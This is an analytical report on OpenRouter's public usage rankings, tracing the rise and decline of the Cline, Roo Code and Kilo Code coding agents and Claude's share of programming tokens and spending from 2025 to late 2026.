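# Coding agents on OpenRouter: Cline, Roo Code, Kilo Code and the share of Claude

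## OpenRouter, its app leaderboard and the three coding agents

OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of AI language models through one account and one programming interface. It also publishes how much text each model and application processes, which provides a public record of the models people choose for different kinds of work. A large part of that work is programming. Three open-source coding tools, Cline, Roo Code and Kilo Code, have been among OpenRouter's heaviest users. In 2025, most of the money programmers spent on OpenRouter went to Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

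### What OpenRouter sells

A developer who wants to try models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek would ordinarily open four accounts, keep four secret keys and pay four bills. With OpenRouter, the developer deposits money once, as credits, and connects the program once. OpenRouter passes each request (a call to a model) to a provider, a company that runs the model, and returns the reply. Several providers may host the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and if one returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next.

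Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. Prompt tokens are the text sent to the model and completion tokens are the text it returns, and OpenRouter usually lists a different price for each. DeepSeek V3.2, a cheap open-weight model, cost $0.28 per million prompt tokens and $0.42 per million completion tokens when Cline added it in December 2025, according to *All Posts*, the archive of Cline's company blog. At those prices, a request with 50,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 completion tokens costs about 1.4 cents. OpenRouter's rankings add the two kinds together, so this request counts as 51,000 tokens. The same text sent to a free model would use roughly as many tokens but cost nothing. A model can therefore lead in tokens and rank far lower in spending, or the reverse.

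OpenRouter adds nothing to the provider's price. It charges a fee when customers buy credits, which is 5.5% of the purchase with a minimum of 80 cents. OpenRouter introduced these rates in *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* (2025). The fee is $5.50 on $100 of credits and 80 cents, or 16%, on $5. Customers can also register their own key from a provider and use it to send requests through OpenRouter. The provider then bills them directly, and OpenRouter charges nothing on the first $25,000 of monthly usage at list prices and 5% above that, at least for pay-as-you-go accounts.

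Alex Atallah and Louis Vichy founded OpenRouter in 2023, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz provided its seed funding. Riley (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal*, reports annualized revenue of roughly $19 million at the end of 2025 and close to $50 million in March 2026. OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what its customers spend on models, so the March figure suggests model spending of about $1 billion a year. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) reported traffic of more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies, and announced its sale to the payments company Stripe. Neither company disclosed the price, but press reports ranged from above $7 billion to above $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion in May. Stripe (2026) announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase. OpenRouter has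 promised that its name, product and roadmap will not change.

### How a coding agent works

The first AI tools for programmers mostly completed the line that a person was already typing. A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files, edit code and run commands in repeated steps until a task is done. Cline, for instance, runs inside a code editor such as Microsoft's VS Code. A typical task goes like this:

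1. The user types a task, say "the login test fails, find out why and fix it". Cline sends this to the model with a set of instructions and a list of the actions available.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a reply that asks the program to act. Here it asks for the contents of the test file. The model has no access to the disk, so Cline opens the file.
3. Cline adds the contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, as a second request.
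4. The next reply is a tool call for an edit. Cline shows the proposed change in the editor, and the user accepts or rejects it.
5. The model then asks to run the test. The user approves the command, Cline runs it, and the output goes back in yet another request.
6. If the test still fails, the cycle continues. If it passes, the model replies with a closing summary and Cline stops.

A three-line fix can easily take ten requests. Early versions of Cline required the user to approve every file change and terminal command. Later versions let the user turn on automatic approval and added a separate Plan mode, in which the model explores the code and lays out a strategy before changing anything.

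The model keeps no memory between requests, so the program has to resend the conversation each time. Prompt caching makes this affordable. The provider stores text it has already received and charges much less when the same text arrives again. Caching lowers the bill without reducing the amount of text sent, which is another reason token counts are a poor guide to spending.

The agent runs on the user's computer and calls the model over a network connection, so it can use any model that produces tool calls reliably. In Cline's settings, the user selects a provider, pastes in a key and chooses a model. Switching from Claude to DeepSeek takes a few seconds, and the user pays directly for either. Traffic from these tools is therefore more informative about models than traffic from a product with one model built in.

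### From Claude Dev to Kilo Code

Saoud Rizwan, a developer, built Cline in July 2024 as "Claude Dev", a losing entry in an Anthropic hackathon, according to *Powerful Through Open Source Principle*, an account by Emergence Capital, one of Cline's investors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had then been out for about ten days. Rizwan posted the project on Reddit and released the code, and it spread from there, according to Cillers Developer Experience's *Meet Saoud Rizwan, Founder/CEO at Cline*. The later name, Cline, comes from "CLI aNd Editor", where CLI means command-line interface. The project's page soon advertised it as number one on OpenRouter.

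Rizwan still runs the company, Cline Bot Inc. The extension is free, but the company sells model access to users who do not want to manage keys. Since June 2026 they can also subscribe to ClinePass, a monthly plan for a selection of open-weight models. Cline Teams adds central billing and usage tracking for organizations, according to AI Engineer's *AI coding agents and developer tools*. The extension was originally called "Claude Dev", but in September 2026 the company launched a desktop program that it advertises as an app for open-weight models.

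The number of people who use Cline is less certain. The company reported five million installations in January 2026 and 11 million users in September. The September figure may well count installations rather than people, because Vercel, a web hosting company that works with Cline, had earlier reported four million installations but more than one million developers.

Roo Code is a fork of Cline, meaning that other developers copied Cline's open-source code and developed it separately. Its identifier in Microsoft's extension store is still "roo-cline". The fork must date from between July 2024, when Cline appeared, and the first months of 2025, when Kilo Code in turn copied Roo Code. Under its chief executive, Matt Rubens, the company earned money from a cloud service with a paid plan. It also ran Roo Code Router, which offered a selection of models at cost.

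In a notice of April 20, 2026, Roo Code (2026) said that on May 15 it would shut down its cloud service and router, refund unused balances and archive the extension's code. Downloads had passed three million by then. It explained that "we don't believe IDEs are the future of coding", referring to the editors in which such extensions run. According to Kilo's *The AI Coding Shakeout Is Here*, the team moved to Roomote, an agent that runs in the cloud and takes instructions through the chat program Slack. Amplifying's *Roo Code* confirms from the project's code repository that the extension closed on schedule. Installed copies still work with a user's own API keys, so some Roo Code traffic can still reach OpenRouter after the shutdown.

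Roo Code's notice recommends Cline to its former users. The migration guide that Kilo (2026) wrote to attract the same users incorrectly lists Roo's recommendation as "None published".

Kilo Code started in 2025 as a fork of Roo Code, so it also inherited code from Cline. Its founders are Scott Breitenother, the chief executive, and Sid Sijbrandij, who also co-founded the software company GitLab. Much of the inherited code is now gone because Kilo rebuilt its VS Code extension on OpenCode, a different open-source agent, and released the new version on April 2, 2026. The old version, with the code from Roo, remained available. Kilo makes its money from model access. Its Kilo Gateway sells the use of more than 500 models at the providers' prices, and Kilo Pass is an add-on subscription at $19, $49 or $199 a month.

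On July 15, 2026, Anaconda (2026), a company best known for distributing Python software packages, announced that it had bought Kilo for an undisclosed price. According to the announcement, Kilo had grown from zero to more than three million developers in sixteen months, and existing products, plans and support would not change. Anaconda's *Numerically Speaking* (2026), a newsletter from the same month, reports that Kilo processes close to 10 trillion tokens a month. That figure covers all of Kilo's usage, including work inside customers' own systems, so it is not comparable to Kilo's total on OpenRouter.

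Of the three tools, then, Cline is independent and growing, Kilo belongs to a larger company, and Roo Code survives only as archived code.

### Which tokens count for which tool

OpenRouter's app leaderboard ranks applications by how many tokens they use across all models each day, week and month. It relies on app attribution, in which an application identifies itself through headers, short labelled lines sent with every request. OpenRouter recognizes four of these headers.

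| Header | Effect |
|---|---|
| HTTP-Referer | Required. Carries the application's web address, which serves as its identity in the rankings. |
| X-OpenRouter-Title | Sets or changes the displayed name. The older form, X-Title, still works. |
| X-OpenRouter-Categories | Optional. Files the application under headings such as "cli-agent" or "ide-extension". |
| X-OpenRouter-App-Visibility | Optional. The value "hidden" keeps a new application out of the public rankings. |

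A request with no HTTP-Referer doesn't count toward any application's total, even if it includes a title. OpenRouter still charges for it and logs the model and token count. If the HTTP-Referer is "localhost", meaning the developer's own machine, the request also needs a title, since otherwise thousands of unrelated projects would share one identity.

The option to hide is recent, and OpenRouter's *App Attribution*, an earlier version of the same rules, does not mention it. The option works only on the first request that an application ever sends. An established tool such as Cline therefore cannot leave the leaderboard by changing a header and would have to contact OpenRouter's support staff, but a new company can keep its traffic out of public view from the start.

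Each application supplies its own address, so the leaderboard is only as accurate as the headers. If a fork's developers forgot to replace the original application's address, the leaderboard would count the fork's usage toward the original's total.

A Cline user can buy OpenRouter credits, paste an OpenRouter key into Cline's settings and pick a Claude model. Every request then goes to OpenRouter with Cline's address attached. OpenRouter counts the tokens for Cline on the app leaderboard, records the use of Claude and deducts the cost from the user's credits. This is the simplest case and the one the leaderboard captures well.

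If the same person replaces the OpenRouter key with one from Anthropic, the editor, model and work stay the same, but the requests go straight to Anthropic, so Cline's and Claude's totals on OpenRouter fall. Connecting a ChatGPT subscription to Cline, which has been possible since January 2026, has the same effect. The totals need not fall if the user registers the Anthropic key with OpenRouter and keeps sending requests through OpenRouter. Those requests still carry their headers, and the attribution rules make no exception for them, even though the payment goes to Anthropic.

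Some tools also sell model access. The customer, who may never have heard of OpenRouter, pays the tool, which sends the requests through its own OpenRouter account. OpenRouter credits the tokens to the tool if the tool attaches its address.

Kilo fits this description, or did in early 2026. OpenClaw's *Kilo Gateway Provider Integration Design*, a technical plan for connecting the personal agent OpenClaw to Kilo's service, states twice that Kilo Gateway forwards requests to OpenRouter. An outside developer wrote the plan, and it may be out of date. Kilo offers more than 500 models and OpenRouter 400 or so, which suggests that Kilo gets some models from elsewhere, though the two companies may count differently.

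The arrangement also makes two of the measures less accurate. Kilo invites customers to connect "external applications" to its gateway, so Kilo's total could include tokens from programs other than Kilo Code. Kilo Pass also includes bonus credits of up to 50%, so a customer who pays $19 might get as much as $28.50 of model use. OpenRouter would then record more spending than the customer paid.

Cline used to look like a similar case, but on December 16, 2025 the company announced that its own model service now ran on Vercel's AI Gateway, a competitor of OpenRouter. Customers who buy models from Cline have since gone through Vercel, and Cline immediately topped Vercel's leaderboard. OpenRouter now counts only the Cline traffic of people who use their own OpenRouter key. Vercel does not name the router Cline used before. If it was OpenRouter, Cline's total there would have dropped that winter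 even if no one had stopped using Cline.

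## Which coding tools use the most tokens, and what the ranking leaves out

In spring 2025, Cline and Roo Code used far more tokens on OpenRouter than any other application. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected figures from OpenRouter's public pages for the week before April 11. Cline used 315 billion tokens that week and Roo Code 232 billion, while the next application, the chat service Shapes Inc, used 38 billion. OpenRouter was handling a little over 250 billion tokens a day, so the two coding tools made up roughly 30% of its traffic. Their real share may have been slightly higher, because Fradkin could see an application's use of a model only when the application ranked among that model's top 20 public applications.

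Kilo Code joined them within months, and in mid-2025 it celebrated ranking third for the week and sixth for the month. *AI Models Rankings* (Fabrizio, 2025) lists all three tools at the top in July, with 25.7 billion tokens for Cline, 23.3 billion for Kilo Code and 21.4 billion for Roo Code. These figures probably cover a single day, though Fabrizio doesn't give the period, because Cline had used twelve times as much in one week of April. By December, Kilo was advertising the "#1 position on OpenRouter" in a press release.

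### Personal agents overtake the editor tools

The applications that led the ranking in 2026, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, can write code, but people also use them for much else. OpenClaw connects to a person's messaging apps and sends emails, manages files, browses the web and runs commands on their behalf. Hermes Agent, from the AI research group Nous Research, runs continuously, remembers earlier sessions and can start jobs on a schedule.

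OpenRouter publishes token totals for the past day and for roughly the past 30 days. Websites that repeat the numbers often mix them up. For example, RoboRhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw's OpenRouter Top Spot* (2026) describes a 30-day total for OpenClaw as "all-time". That total can't be all-time, because it fell by almost two thirds between early April and late May. OpenRouter's page for a single tool, *Kilo Code*, also has the heading "Last 30 days".

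The 30-day series below starts with a copy of OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* from about April 2. The August figures come from Codesota's *Who burns the most on LLM inference* (2026), a tally of OpenRouter's app pages. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| 30 days to about | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Kilo Code | Cline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2, 2026 | – | 18.6T | 2.35T | 5.89T | 1.42T | OpenRouter |
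| May 12 | 6.61T | 8.8T | – | 5.43T | – | OpenRouter |
| May 23 | 8.52T | 6.84T | 2.47T | 5.13T | – | OpenRouter |
| August 24 | 41.29T | – | 10.09T | 8.08T | 5.30T | Codesota |
| November 24 | 52.9T | – | 46.6T | 22.9T | under 18.3T | OpenRouter |

(T = trillion tokens.)

Hermes Agent first passed OpenClaw on the daily list on May 10, with 224 billion tokens to 186 billion, and led the 30-day list within two weeks. By May 26 it led the daily list by 629 billion to 154 billion (Smith, 2026, *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?*). In August, Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, ranked fifth across all applications, Kilo Code sixth and Cline seventh. Claude Code then grew more than fourfold in three months and had nearly caught up with Hermes Agent by late November. Pi, a coding agent for the command line, ranked fourth in November with 18.3 trillion tokens,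 and Cline ranked lower.

The daily figures include Roo Code, which is too small to make the top of the 30-day list. The spring 2026 figures come from Claw Times, which cites an analysis by Digital Applied, and from opcldatabase's *OpenRouter Coding Leaderboard* (2026). The September figures come from two copies of OpenRouter's ranking of coding agents.

| One day | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Kilo Code | Cline | Roo Code | Source |
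|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2026 | 64B | 822B | 166B | 302B | 97.2B | 20.9B | Claw Times |
| April 28 | 178B | – | 84B | 188B | 19.5B | 15.6B | opcldatabase |
| May 4 | 217B | 240B | 84.2B | 160B | 21.8B | 17.3B | opcldatabase |
| September 17 | 1,710B | 186B | 959B | 508B | 410B | 6.8B | OpenRouter |
| September 22 | 1,470B | 163B | 499B | 386B | 340B | 6.7B | OpenRouter |
| November 24 | 1,750B | 488B | 1,860B | 762B | under 593B | – | OpenRouter |

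(B = billion tokens.)

Daily token totals are noisy. Claude Code's total fell by almost half between September 17 and 22, both ordinary weekdays. One day's ranking is therefore weak evidence that a tool is gaining or losing users, and Claude Code's first place on November 24 may not last.

Kilo Code and Cline were both losing traffic when Hermes Agent passed them in the spring. Kilo Code's 30-day total fell from 5.89 trillion tokens in early April to 5.13 trillion in late May, and Cline's daily total fell from 97 billion to about 20 billion during April. Both then grew quickly. Kilo Code's 30-day total more than quadrupled between late May and November, and Cline's was almost four times as large in August as in April. OpenClaw also recovered, and OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page from the autumn shows 13.6 trillion tokens, about twice the late-May total, although OpenClaw ranked only ninth for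 the day. Usage of Roo Code, which is no longer maintained, fell from 17.3 billion tokens a day shortly before its developers archived it in May to 6.7 billion in September, when it ranked 21st among coding agents.

An editor extension mostly works while a programmer has a task open, but Hermes Agent, a personal agent, can work through the night on scheduled jobs, and its users need not be programmers. This probably explains part of its lead, though token totals don't show whether it has more users or each one uses it more heavily. The totals also don't show where OpenClaw's traffic went in April and May. Its users may have switched to Hermes Agent, or they may have kept OpenClaw and connected it directly to a model company.

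### Which applications count as coding agents

In a mid-November copy of OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings*, Hermes Agent is first among both coding agents and productivity apps, with the same 2.06 trillion tokens for the day in each category. OpenRouter evidently credits an application's whole total to every category in which it appears, so tokens used to sort someone's email with Hermes Agent also count toward its coding total.

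Developers choose the categories for their own applications, and some of the results are odd. The site hellominds.ai appears under productivity, creative and entertainment, with 77.1 billion tokens in each. The top 50 in OpenRouter's *Coding Agents Rankings* for September 22 include programs called Hospital Digest and StakeBetApp.

Recategorizing a tool can also look like a change in the market. OpenClaw was missing from the coding list on April 28, although it had been the largest application on all of OpenRouter a few weeks earlier. On May 4 it was first on the list with 240 billion tokens, most likely because it had gained the coding label. Its arrival by itself cut every other tool's share of the category by 19%. Roo Code and Kilo Code both descend from Cline, so the commentary at opcldatabase is wrong to describe OpenClaw as winning users back from its own forks. Kilo Code did use fewer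 tokens on May 4 than on April 28, but Cline and Roo Code both used more.

The ranking is more informative about tools that people use almost entirely for programming. On November 24, Claude Code ranked first among these, followed by OpenAI's Codex with 838 billion tokens, Kilo Code and pi. On the mid-November day, Codex had used only 272 billion tokens and ranked behind Kilo Code and pi.

### How much AI use the ranking covers

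Even on OpenRouter, the leading applications account for a minority of the traffic. OpenRouter processed 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The four largest public applications used about 141 trillion in the 30 days to November 24. The two periods overlap only partly, but the four applications' share is clearly below a fifth. In April 2025, Cline and Roo Code alone had about 30%.

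Most of the rest also seems to come from automated programs. OpenRouter classifies customers' keys as human, mixed or agentic based on usage patterns, and agentic keys used about 600 trillion tokens in October, 76% of the total. Much of this must come from smaller applications, companies' internal systems, and programs that hide their traffic or send no identifying header. OpenRouter advertised more than 250,000 applications in September.

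OpenRouter is in turn a small part of the world's AI use. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, put it at about 2% of all tokens. The three economists, who worked with data licensed from OpenRouter, reach the figure in three steps:

1. OpenRouter was processing about 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026.
2. Google disclosed that it alone was processing 3.2 quadrillion a month. With an allowance for the other large providers, the world's total comes to between 5 and 7 quadrillion.
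3. Dividing 100 trillion by these totals gives between 1.4% and 2%.

So 2% is the top of their range. The weakest step is the estimate of 2 to 4 quadrillion tokens for companies other than Google, although Borri and colleagues note that it is consistent with Goldman Sachs projections.

The estimate is also getting old. OpenRouter's October total was almost eight times the May rate. If use elsewhere had not grown, OpenRouter's share would now be above 10%. Use elsewhere surely has grown, so the current share is probably lower, but it is above 2% unless everyone else also grew about eightfold.

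OpenRouter could handle a larger share of the world's AI programming than of its AI use in general. Borri and colleagues warn that its data likely overrepresent developers, while Google's token total presumably includes a lot of text from search and consumer products.

### Tools that reach their models another way

The best-known coding tools don't normally reach models through OpenRouter. A Claude Code subscriber pays Anthropic between $20 and $200 a month, and the requests go to Anthropic. OpenRouter counts Claude Code's tokens only when someone has set it up to send requests there. One reason to do so is to use Claude Code with a different model. On OpenRouter's *Claude Code* page from the autumn, more than half of the month's tokens went to other companies' models.

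Revenue gives a rough idea of how much the ranking leaves out. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, which gathers public evidence on 47 agents, lists more than $2.5 billion for Claude Code as of February 2026, presumably an annual rate. Judging by OpenRouter's fee income in March, all its customers combined were spending about $1 billion a year on models. Even if all of that spending had gone through Claude Code, it would have been less than half of what Claude Code was earning elsewhere.

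Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is even less visible. In 2025, Fradkin noted that Cursor either did not use OpenRouter or did not disclose its usage. It now has an entry, but ranked only 13th among coding agents on September 22, with 28.4 billion tokens, behind Lemonade, a tool for making Roblox games. Amplifying lists Cursor's revenue at $4 billion as of June. GitHub Copilot, which had 4.7 million paying users in January, was not in the top 50 on either September day.

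OpenRouter counted 8.08 trillion tokens for Kilo Code in the 30 days to August 24. Anaconda had reported nearly 10 trillion a month for all of Kilo's usage, so the leaderboard seems to capture most of it. The leaderboard seems to capture a much smaller part of Claude Code's usage, so comparing the two totals makes Kilo Code look larger relative to Claude Code than it is.

### Comparison with public code

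Another way to compare coding tools is by their public work. Amplifying counts the pull requests on GitHub, a code-hosting site, that it can attribute to an agent. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a software project.

| Tool | Attributed pull requests, autumn 2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter, September 22 | Coding rank on OpenRouter that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.1 million | 120B | 8th |
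| Claude Code | 4.2 million | 499B | 2nd |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.9 million | – | not in top 50 |
| Cursor | 614,000 | 28.4B | 13th |
| Kilo Code | 7,074 | 386B | 3rd |

Claude Code is near the top of both records, but they differ on almost everything else. Codex has about 720 times as many attributed pull requests as Kilo Code, yet Kilo Code used three times as many tokens on OpenRouter that day. The contrast is starker for Hermes Agent. In August, Amplifying ranked it 39th of 47 agents in the index while noting that it was the top coding app on OpenRouter, with about 2.5 times Claude Code's volume.

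The pull request count favors agents that work in the cloud and open pull requests themselves, because these are easy to find. Kilo Code and Cline usually change files on the user's own computer. The user then submits the work under their own name, often with no sign that an agent helped. Kilo Code has more users than its 7,074 pull requests would suggest. Amplifying's *Kilo Code* page lists 1.7 million installations since October 2025 through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software. For every tool, the count also omits work in private repositories, where most companies keep their code.

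Hermes Agent may rank low for the same reason, since it too can edit code without signing the result. It would also rank low if most of its tokens went to tasks other than programming. Neither record is detailed enough to show which explanation matters more.

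## Claude's share of programming, and the models that challenged it

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. It found that Claude accounted for over 60% of spending on programming for most of the second half of 2025.

Three of the study's five authors work at OpenRouter and two at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an early investor in the company. The seed round was $12.5 million, according to Help Net Security's *OpenRouter raises $40 million to simplify AI model overload*, and a16z writes that it "took a big swing" at the next round too. Both companies benefit if OpenRouter's data looks important, so there is reason to be wary of the study's claim that the platform is "a representative lens" on AI use. The counts themselves come from OpenRouter's logs.

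### How the study identified programming

Aubakirova and colleagues relied on subject labels and never saw what users wrote. OpenRouter produces the labels from a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from customers who share data in return for a discount. It passes up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to a Google text classifier, which returns labels with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers ignored labels scoring below 0.5 and counted a request as programming if its label was programming or computer science.

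A thousand characters is fewer than 200 words, and a coding agent's request normally opens with standing instructions much longer than that. The text being classified may therefore include the statement that the model is a coding assistant but not the user's task. This is an inference, because the study doesn't specify whether the standing instructions count as part of the prompt. If this is right, a Cline user's request for help with a cover letter would be classified as programming. Code written through a personal agent might be classified as "technology", a category that consists mostly of intelligent assistants and productivity software. The error is probably small for editor tools, because their users mostly write code.

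By this method, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% in November. Programming almost certainly grew a lot, but the data don't support figures this precise. The first figure is hard to interpret because OpenRouter only began consistent tagging in May 2025. Most of the study's charts also leave out prompts that fit no category, which raises the share of every named category.

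### What the 60% measures

Claude's share of programming spend fell below 60% for the first time in the week of November 17, 2025. Google's share held steady at about 15%, and OpenAI's rose from roughly 2% in July to about 8%.

The study describes these percentages as shares of spending in its text but as shares of requests in the chart's caption. The chart omits xAI, whose model had "substantial usage" but was free for a time.

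Two rough calculations suggest that "spend" is correct:

- Users paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. Programming as a whole cost about $0.73 per million, the median across the study's task categories. If Claude cost 2.7 times the average and took 60% of the money, it had about 23% of programming tokens.
- A 2025 page from OpenRouter, probably from the autumn, lists 738 billion tokens for Anthropic, 13.2% of the total. According to the venture investor Tunguz (2025), programming made up 60% of Anthropic's use. If it also made up half of all tokens on OpenRouter, Claude had about 16% of programming tokens.

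Claude's share of requests could have reached 60% only if its requests were far shorter than other programming requests, and nothing suggests that they were.

The same page shows that Claude was probably not the most heavily used model family for programming. It lists 1.6 trillion tokens for xAI. Programming made up 45% of xAI's use in November, according to Tunguz, and more than 80% for much of the year, according to the study. Even at 45%, xAI would have about 720 billion programming tokens, compared with roughly 440 billion for Claude, though programmers paid Anthropic more.

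### Why programmers paid more for Claude

In early 2025 developers trusted few models to produce reliable tool calls. Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini accounted for most of the tokens in requests that made tools available to the model. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged more prompt tokens than any other model on OpenRouter that spring. Cline had started as "Claude Dev", so its early users were on Claude.

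Cheaper models were available throughout. According to the study, users paid $0.39 per million tokens for DeepSeek V3 and $0.15 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, after caching discounts. Claude Sonnet 4 cost five times as much as DeepSeek V3 and thirteen times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but was used more than either. The study's explanation is that programmers' time is expensive, so a fix that works the first time is worth a few dollars. This is plausible, though whether the fixes worked can't be confirmed from usage logs.

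Many of Claude's early users also stayed. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still active in month five, a much higher share than in later groups. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that these users had a problem no earlier model could solve, built their work around the first model that solved it, and had little reason to switch. Another possible explanation is that people who try a model in its first month are heavier users.

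The 40% figure is also unusual. Borri and colleagues followed about half a million new Anthropic accounts and found that 12.8% were still active in the twelfth week. That was the highest share among five large model makers (Meta's was 6.4%), though DeepSeek kept a larger share of its users for the first five weeks.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked how usage of other models changed when a new one arrived. New Claude Sonnet models drew their tokens mainly from earlier Sonnets and had little effect on other companies' models.

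### Gemini, Qwen, Grok and GLM

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to Claude as an expensive model that people kept using. Its June 2025 users stayed at about the same 40% rate. In autumn 2025 it processed more tokens than any other reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering). But programming fell to about 18% of Google's tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025, and Google's share of programming spend stayed flat.

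Qwen3 Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, competed on price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence. In mid-2025 Qwen3 Coder helped Chinese models reach a majority of the programming done with open-weight models, though closed models still handled most programming overall. By the last quarter, open-weight models from outside China, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, had taken much of that share. By Tunguz's account, open-weight models briefly reached 35% of OpenRouter's tokens that summer, then fell to between 22% and 25%, but the study itself puts them at about a third in late 2025.

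xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 and made it free at launch inside Cline, Roo Code and Kilo Code. Its use grew enormously, but Demirer and colleagues found no immediate drop in the use of other models. Much of the new traffic was probably work that people would not have paid for, or would not have given to an agent at all.

On February 12, 2026, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5, an open-weight model for long programming tasks, and Kilo Code offered it to its users. Its successors GLM 5.3 Flash and GLM 5.3 together used 16.3 trillion tokens in a week of early December 2026, and in October Z.ai had almost twice Anthropic's share of requests.

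### What happens when a free model starts to cost money

Grok Code Fast 1 kept much of its traffic after the free launch. In the study's latest data, from November 2025, it processed more tokens than any other reasoning model, even excluding the free launch access. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, in a copy from about January 2026, lists it second among all models with 1.98 trillion tokens, apparently over 30 days, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.53 trillion. But by October no Grok model was in the top ten.

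A free model can also skew the data on who uses a company's models. Programming dominated xAI's traffic until late November 2025, when consumer applications began offering an xAI model for free. Within weeks, roleplay and academic work made up a noticeable part of the traffic.

The clearest case is MiniMax M3.1 Flash, whose free and paid versions OpenRouter counts separately. In the week to about October 25, 2026, OpenRouter recorded 12.6 trillion tokens for the free version, an average of 1.8 trillion a day. On the last day of that week, the free version was no longer in the daily top ten, and the paid version had doubled overnight to 678 billion tokens. The free period had almost certainly just ended. Six weeks later, the paid version was still at about 660 billion tokens a day, so a little over a third of the traffic remained after the model stopped being free.

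Free models also caused much of Claude's decline in token share. An unofficial copy of OpenRouter's coding page from May 2026 lists a free preview of Hy3, from the Chinese company Tencent, at 29.6% of programming tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 3.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 3.0%. The copy is weak evidence, but if its figures are right, free models don't explain the whole decline. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that users paid for, had 22%, more than three times the share of the two Claude models combined.

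### Tokens and money in 2026

Figures for Claude's share vary widely because they measure different things. The April figures below are estimates from Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026).

| Period | Measure | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | All tokens | about 25% |
| Mid-2025 to mid-November 2025 | Money spent on programming | over 60% |
| Autumn 2025 | All tokens | 13.2% |
| April 2026 | All tokens | about 12% |
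| May 2026 | Programming tokens, two leading Claude models | 6.6% |
| Late October 2026 | All text requests | 5.5% |

Only the second row is about money, so the other rows support the conclusion that Claude's share of use has fallen, but not that its share of spending has.

Borri and colleagues had access to the amounts customers actually paid. In the week of April 13, 2026, open-weight models processed 48.4% of tokens but accounted for only 15.3% of spending, so a token from a closed model cost about five times as much on average. Two years earlier, when OpenRouter was tiny, open-weight models had 84.4% of tokens and 48.1% of spending. Their share of tokens has partly recovered since 2025, but both shares remain far below those earlier levels.

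Their data also gives a rough range for the largest company's share of spending. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index for spending was 3,436 in April 2026, which means the largest company had between 34% and 59% of all spending on OpenRouter. Borri and colleagues don't name the company, but it was almost certainly Anthropic. Codesota estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than any other model that month, though Anthropic had only about 12% of tokens.

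The gap in tokens has since widened. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed Claude Opus 5.5 fourth in the week to December 7, 2026, with 9.82 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was first with 77.8 trillion, nearly eight times as many. Codesota found in April that premium models cost 10 to 30 times as much per token as cheap ones. If that price ratio still holds, Opus 5.5 brought in more revenue than the DeepSeek model.

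Use of Anthropic's models has grown greatly even though their share has fallen. OpenRouter processed 15.6 trillion tokens in the last week of Borri and colleagues' data, so Anthropic's 12% came to roughly 1.9 trillion. Opus 5.5 alone now processes five times that in a week.

Claude's current share of programming spending is harder to determine. OpenRouter has replaced the Google labels with its own classification, which separates code from data work, agent tasks and general use. The data feed described in OpenRouter's *Task classification market share* gives each task's share of requests and tokens but no dollar amounts, so it can't extend the 60% series beyond November 2025.

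### Two economics papers on turnover and price

Demirer and colleagues collected their data from OpenRouter's public pages and checked many of the results against company-level data from Microsoft Azure. They could see tokens and list prices but not what anyone paid. Borri and colleagues used licensed records of each user's daily spending on each model, and they argue that several of the earlier conclusions change once payments are visible.

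One of these is that the leaders change constantly. Demirer and colleagues report that the top model usually lasts only a few months. The ten leading models of late 2025 had just 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. Borri and colleagues respond that, by dollars, the market is consolidating. The numbers in their appendix support a more limited claim:

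| | By tokens | By dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 models still in the top 10 after 12 weeks | 35% | 35% |
| Top-10 companies still in the top 10 after 12 weeks | 85% | 80% |
| Concentration among models, January 2024 to April 2026 | 1,058 → 333 | 976 → 959 |
| Concentration among companies, same period | 1,509 → 1,117 | 1,996 → 3,436 |

Over twelve weeks, individual models lose their places just as quickly whether ranked by dollars or by tokens. But concentration among companies rose 72% by dollars and fell by tokens. Both papers can be right, because customers can keep changing models while more of their money goes to the same company. This would happen if new Sonnets mostly replaced old ones. A 2026 version of the first paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, still reports frequent turnover among models and companies.

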